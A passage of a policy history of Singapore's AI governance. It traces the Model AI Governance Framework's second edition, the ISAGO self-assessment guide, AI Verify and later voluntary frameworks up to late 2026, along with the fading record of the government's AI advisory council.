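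The suggestions the PDPC did not accept are easier to identify. The second edition does not discuss harms of representation or competitive pressure, and it does not state companies' social responsibility. The definition of AI still refers to simulating human traits, though the PDPC added that AI may produce "an output or decision". Iswaran's foreword mentions GPT-2, an early text generator, but the advice on human involvement is still about decisions. The PDPC's changes were closer to the group's procedural suggestions than to its ideas about what companies owe society.

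### Examples from companies

The group had also criticised the UCARE.AI case study, arguing that automation does not guarantee fairness because a system without income data can still discriminate through other data that closely track income. It asked for a more detailed example covering each part of the framework. The PDPC removed the case study and added shorter illustrations from eight companies, which IMDA listed in an annex to its announcement: CUJO AI, Mastercard, Grab, Suade Labs, Symphony AyasdiAI, pymetrics, Facebook and MSD.

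Two of these show how a company might choose a level of human involvement. Grab, a ride-hailing company, allocates over 5,000 trips a minute and leaves humans out of the loop, because nobody could review so many decisions and a poor match rarely endangers anyone. Suade Labs, whose software helps banks comply with regulations, keeps a human in the loop because a mistake could be expensive and experts need to interpret the results. Both examples are more useful than the food shop, though Grab's reasoning leaves out how its allocations affect drivers' earnings.

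The example from pymetrics, which assesses job applicants, comes closest to the measurable fairness that the Working Group wanted. The company follows an American guideline called the four-fifths rule. If its system selects 50 of 100 men, it must select at least 40 of 100 equally qualified women. The PDPC presented this as one company's practice and did not recommend a threshold for others.

Facebook is a more awkward choice. The Working Group had suggested citing social media feeds as a cause of political polarisation. The PDPC instead used Facebook's News Feed as an example of good communication, because the company explained to users why they saw particular posts. The illustration does not cover the harm that even a well-explained feed can do.

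### Softer wording

The PDPC also softened much of its advice. On internal governance, the first edition said companies "should include some or all of the following features", while the second said they "may wish to consider including features that are relevant". On safety-critical systems, the first edition said companies "should ensure that a person be allowed to assume control", while the second said only that "it would be prudent" to do so. The first edition said companies "should put in place" channels for feedback and review, and the second said they "are encouraged to" do so.

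The new wording may suit a voluntary guide better. The PDPC could not enforce "should", and the same document had to serve hospitals, banks and small shops. The second edition also contains more advice than the first, and a company might give up on the framework if every item sounded compulsory. *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, says the range of examples reinforces the framework's "neutral and flexible nature".

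The other reading is that the PDPC was asking less of companies. Customers and employees can hold a company even to voluntary guidance, and it is easier to criticise a company for failing to do what it should than for failing to consider something. This objection has little force for internal governance, where a small company may not need a committee, but more for safety-critical systems. The first edition already allowed companies to shut a system down safely if human control was not possible, so it is hard to see why a responsible company would need the extra latitude.

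### The self-assessment guide

The PDPC and IMDA wrote the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO) with the World Economic Forum, which published it as the *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). It turns the framework into 64 numbered questions, half of them about data and algorithms, with practical suggestions beside them. Some questions are labelled "Relevant only in limited scenarios", and companies should not try to adopt every suggestion.

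One question in ISAGO is whether the company put "the appropriate level of human involvement" in place after assessing the possible harm. ISAGO suggests a human in the loop where human judgment would greatly improve the decision, such as pricing a commodity bid worth millions of dollars. It suggests leaving humans out where a system makes thousands or millions of small decisions, such as forecasting an airline's need for spare parts. With a human over the loop, the system could refer a case to staff whenever its confidence falls below a set level.

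This is more practical than the matrix alone. The bank in the earlier example could let its system handle clear applications and send doubtful ones to a loan officer. But a system can assign high confidence to a wrong decision, especially about people who are poorly represented in its data, and the officer would never see those applications. ISAGO also lets companies consider operating costs and a smoother experience for customers, either of which could justify less human involvement. It has no scores or pass mark, so two companies with very different standards could both answer yes to the same question.

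ISAGO may also contain the clearest sign of the Working Group's influence. The group had recommended checking a system's error rates "when applied to different subgroups of the target population", and ISAGO makes the same suggestion in the same nine words. The group had taken the idea from a book on data ethics, so ISAGO may have drawn on the same book, but the shared wording makes coincidence less likely. ISAGO does not name the group among the 44 organisations it thanks, though it does name Alibaba, DBS, Google, Microsoft and Temasek, which all had executives on the council. IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* put the number of contributors at over 60, so the published list is incomplete.

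### How many companies used the framework?

PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, released with the second edition, has longer accounts from eight organisations. DBS described using AI against money laundering, HSBC for loan applications, and Ngee Ann Polytechnic for student admissions. The others were Visa, MSD, Callsign, Omada Health and UCARE.AI, which had appeared in an earlier case study and now provided a new one. A second volume, PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* (2020), followed in October.

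IMDA announced that fifteen global companies had "taken up" the framework, in a press release that CUJO AI, one of the featured companies, reposted as *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020). Computer Weekly reported that more than fifteen organisations had adopted it. The figure of fifteen probably comes from the PDPC's own examples. The second edition includes eight companies and the compendium eight organisations, with MSD in both, so there are fifteen in total.

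It is also unclear what taking up the framework involved. OpenGov Asia's *Singapore launches new AI initiatives at World Economic Forum* referred to "takeup and alignment", and PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) described organisations that had "implemented or aligned" their practices. A company whose practices already resembled the advice could count as aligned without changing anything. The number is therefore evidence that some well-known organisations were willing to endorse the framework publicly, but not that it changed how they used AI.

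A pilot in mid-2019 provides better evidence of use. *From principles to practice* describes how Deutsche Bank, the law firm Linklaters, Microsoft, Standard Chartered and Visa tested the framework together with the Monetary Authority's principles, at the invitation of both regulators. They applied the guidance to three uses of AI in finance, one of which was predicting which payment cards customers would use for travel. Visa's version of that case went into the compendium. The companies worked through the guidance on real systems, although they chose the systems themselves.

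### What the council did for the second edition

The second edition credits the council once, where it says that the PDPC proposes the edition "with advice from the Advisory Council". The first edition used almost the same words, but Iswaran's 2019 foreword also named the council among the bodies shaping Singapore's plans for AI. His 2020 foreword does not mention the council and instead credits companies and the international expert groups. Neither ISAGO nor the PDPC's announcement of all three publications mentions the council.

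The council was still part of official plans. IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020), a fact sheet for that year's budget debate, lists it first among three "interlinked" initiatives, ahead of the framework and the research programme. But neither edition of the framework attributes any particular change to the council. The Working Group, which had no official role, left a much clearer public record of what it wanted.

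## The council and Singapore's voluntary approach after 2020

Two weeks after the second edition came out, the government gave its fullest account of the council's work. Murali Pillai, a member of Parliament, had asked what the council was doing about data that companies obtain without people's specific knowledge or consent. MCI did not mention consent in its reply, but said that the council had given "valuable input" to ISAGO and the compendium of use cases, encouraged companies to adopt the Model Framework, and guided SMU's research programme.

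In March 2020 Leon Perera, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether the government planned to introduce binding rules. MCI replied that it had no immediate plans for new laws because AI was "still nascent", and listed the council among the measures already in place (MCI, 2020). The council was therefore also part of the government's answer to people who wanted legislation.

### The guide to job redesign

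The council's next known project dealt with employment, which the first edition of the Model Framework had left to other forums. In 2019 the council invited the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, a research centre at SUTD, to suggest how companies could bring AI into the workplace when many workers were anxious about it. The resulting guide, PDPC's *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI* (2020), came out on 4 December. IMDA, the PDPC and the centre worked under the council's guidance, according to SUTD's news item about the launch, also titled *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI* (2020).

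The guide treats a job as a collection of tasks. A company lists the tasks, estimates which ones AI could do or help with, and decides whether to use it for them. It then asks managers and employees which tasks they value, sets a timetable, and combines the remaining tasks into a new job. For example, the guide divides an information security analyst's job into eleven tasks. If software took over monitoring virus reports, the analyst might spend more time training colleagues.

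This is a sensible way to plan, but it mainly helps people who keep their jobs. The PDPC wrote that the guide did not suggest any "moral obligation against retrenchment", and that it neither covered the ethics of firing nor helped displaced workers find jobs. Rajah's foreword calls building trust with employees "an uncompromising priority", which is hard to reconcile with leaving out what employees probably fear most.

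The consultation was a little broader than before. The PDPC thanked 35 contributors, including two individual academics and the National Trades Union Congress, Singapore's union federation. No union had been among those thanked in either edition of the Model Framework. Most of the contributors were still companies, including Alibaba, DBS, Google and Microsoft.

The guide is also the best evidence that the council started a project itself. In the preface, Chan Heng Chee writes that the council approached the researchers. She was both a member of the council and chair of the centre it invited. The centre had studied the future of work since 2014 and was an obvious choice, but there appears to be no public record of how the council chose it or whether Chan took part in the decision.

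### AI Verify

In May 2022 IMDA and the PDPC launched AI Verify, a set of software tests and checklists that companies can use to assess their own AI systems. MCI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) credits the council's guidance but does not describe it. The press release quotes one member, Chia Song Hwee of Temasek, who welcomed the toolkit as a way to put ideas about responsible AI into practice. Ten companies had tested it or given feedback, including DBS, Google and Microsoft, all of which had executives on the original council.

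AI Verify goes further than ISAGO because some of its results are measurements. The 2022 version referred to eleven principles, according to *AI Verify*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. That version assessed three of them (explainability, robustness and fairness) with both software tests and document checks, and another five with document checks alone. It did not yet assess security, data governance, or the wider effects on society and the environment.

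AI Verify kept the Model Framework's three levels of human involvement as something for a company to document. The bank in the earlier loan example could use the toolkit to measure whether its model treated groups of applicants differently, but for human oversight it would only have to show that it had defined the loan officer's role.

The 2022 version also had no pass marks, though IMDA planned to develop some for particular uses. The ministry stated that AI Verify "does not define ethical standards" and does not guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. AI Verify checks a company's claims about its own system, and the company runs the checks. Running them itself protects the company's confidential code and data, but also lets it keep poor results private.

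In June 2023 Josephine Teo, who had succeeded Iswaran as minister, announced a foundation to develop the toolkit further. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) described the foundation's purpose as drawing on open-source developers around the world to build better testing tools. Google and Microsoft were among its leading members, which gave them a formal way to shape Singapore's AI testing that did not depend on the council.

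### The last trace of the council

Mentions of the council become rare after 2020. Asia Tech x Singapore (2021), a technology event, described Rajah as the council's chairman when he moderated an online session that July. The next clear signs of the council are the launch of AI Verify in 2022 and two answers in Parliament in 2023.

The first of these came on 21 April, after He Ting Ru, an opposition member, asked whether Singapore was reviewing its approach given proposed rules in the European Union and China. MCI (2023) replied that "we engage our industry and international counterparts" through the council and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group. On 9 May, in an answer about ChatGPT and human values, MCI (2023) wrote that it did so "regularly", which is the last reliable evidence that the council was active.

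Later government answers do not mention the council. In July 2023, for example, Tin Pei Ling, a member of the governing party, asked whether the government would study the feasibility of a new AI regulator. MCI (2023) defended its existing approach and listed the Model Framework, AI Verify and its work with other governments.

The government does not appear to have announced the council's end or named a successor, so it would be wrong to conclude that the council closed that summer. It may have gone on meeting privately, or its members may have stopped meeting. Changes in membership are equally hard to trace because the 2018 list, which IMDA also issued as an annex, *Council Members of the Advisory Council*, seems to be the only full one. Chia was still a member in May 2022, by then as Temasek International's deputy chief executive, but it is unclear how many of the others remained.

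### Minutes and interests

The council does not appear to have published minutes, formal terms of reference or a register of its members' interests. The nearest thing to minutes is the brief account of its first meeting in 2018, and that year's announcements come closest to terms of reference.

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body set up at about the same time, was more open. CDEI's *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* sets out the board's terms of reference for 2021 to 2023, which the responsible minister approved. The board also published a register of each member's business interests, public appointments and political activity. The CDEI's published minutes for January 2022 list the attendees, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and record that nobody declared a new interest. The board closed on 9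 September 2023, according to a notice on each of these documents.

Publishing minutes can make members less candid. The head of a bank may be willing to tell a small private group that a lending model went wrong, but not if the remark will appear online under the bank's name. Officials may also want to test an unpopular idea before they have to defend it. If every word is public, members may say only what their employers' press offices would approve, and even accurate minutes will be of little use.

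This is a good reason to keep some discussions private, but it doesn't justify publishing so little. Publishing members' interests, terms of reference, meeting dates and a short list of unattributed recommendations would not have revealed what anyone said. A register of interests would have been especially useful because the council tilted towards industry. Readers could have compared the recommendations with the PDPC's changes, as they can with the Working Group's comments.

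### What later frameworks kept and changed

The Model Framework has remained in public view longer than the council. In early February 2024 the digital ministers of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, endorsed a regional guide to AI governance and ethics at a meeting in Singapore. Like the Model Framework, the guide is voluntary. It covers the same four areas under almost the same headings and keeps the idea of matching human involvement to the risk of harm. The main changes are that it lists seven principles instead of two and includes recommendations for governments as well as companies.

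MCI (2024) reported wide consultation on the ASEAN guide, giving as examples China, Japan, the United States, the International Telecommunication Union and companies across the region. It did not mention the council, and its examples included no consumer groups or unions.

Singapore's framework for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, departs further from the original. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation released a draft in January 2024 and finished it in the middle of that year. The new framework covers nine subjects instead of the four areas, including incident reporting and ways to trace where content came from. It also gives the developers of AI models more responsibility, which partly reverses the first edition's shift towards the companies that deploy AI.

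While the draft was open for comment, See Jinli Jean, a nominated member of Parliament, asked whether the ministry would extend its consultation beyond technology firms to workers and consumer groups. The ministry answered that it welcomed views from everyone, including unions and consumer groups, and that the public could comment until 15 March. This was much the same approach as in 2019. Although anyone could respond, a small consumer group usually lacks the staff that a technology company employs to answer such documents. The Working Group had asked the PDPC to seek people out, which takes more effort than an open invitation.

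In early 2026 Singapore added a framework for AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. In Petir's *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), an article in the governing party's magazine, Teo called it the "Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI" and said it would help organisations manage such systems "whilst ensuring human oversight". Human oversight was also the central concern in 2019, but it is harder to apply to agents. A doctor can review one suggested diagnosis before acting on it, but a person supervising an agent that sends emails, moves files and buys things may face hundreds of small actions and will have to choose which of them need approval.

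It is harder to tell who was consulted on the framework for agents. There is no good evidence that the council advised on this framework, the ASEAN guide or the framework for generative AI, though it could have done so privately.

### Singapore's position in late 2026

Singapore still relies mostly on voluntary guidance, and there is no sign of a general AI law. In October 2025, Andre Low, an opposition member, asked about legislation on AI agents. MDDI (2025), the renamed communications ministry, answered that broad laws already covered many of the risks. It cited the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act, along with guidance for particular sectors. A few narrow rules are binding, such as a 2024 law against deepfakes of election candidates.

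The newest guidance on personal data is firmer than the Model Framework. On 20 July 2026 the PDPC released advisory guidelines on generative AI, under which companies should tell consumers when they use personal data to train a model. GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity* explained that companies could previously rely on a general notice, such as one saying they used data to personalise services. The new notices should cover the type of data, how the company uses it, and how consumers can opt out or withdraw consent. Pillai had raised a closely related subject six years earlier.

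Press reports differed on whether companies must comply with the guidelines. Tabla, a Singapore newspaper, wrote that companies "will need to inform consumers", while GovInsider referred both to requirements and to "encouraging" companies. The guidelines are advisory, but they explain how the PDPC applies a binding Act. A company that ignores them could therefore breach the Act, whereas ignoring the Model Framework has no legal consequence of its own.

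The government also wants AI products to carry labels. In May 2026 Teo said the government was discussing labels with technology companies and "may start with a voluntary framework", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026). That month Cassandra Lee, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government would make age checks and default safety settings compulsory alongside the labels (MDDI, 2026).

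The first version appeared in July and is voluntary. IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* asks companies that offer chatbots to publish an "info card", which Teo compared to a medicine label. According to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026), the card explains what the chatbot can and cannot do, how the provider handles safety and personal data, and where users can report a problem. A standard card is more useful than the general disclosure the Model Framework advised, because customers can compare chatbots and notice when a provider has left something out.

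The most prominent AI body is now the National AI Council, which the government set up in February 2026 to direct national AI strategy, including programmes in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs it, and the members Mothership (2026) listed first are ministers. The announcement does not present it as the Advisory Council's successor, and a committee of ministers cannot supply the outside advice the older council was meant to give. For industry's views, the government still has the AI Verify Foundation, public consultations and direct talks with companies.

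Wong has asked for stricter arrangements internationally. *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements. Later that month, he proposed that willing countries start with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026). These proposals are compatible with Singapore's voluntary approach at home, since a small country may reasonably think that it cannot regulate the largest AI developers alone. But an outside audit is much more than Singapore asks of companies domestically, where AI Verify still relies on them to test themselves.
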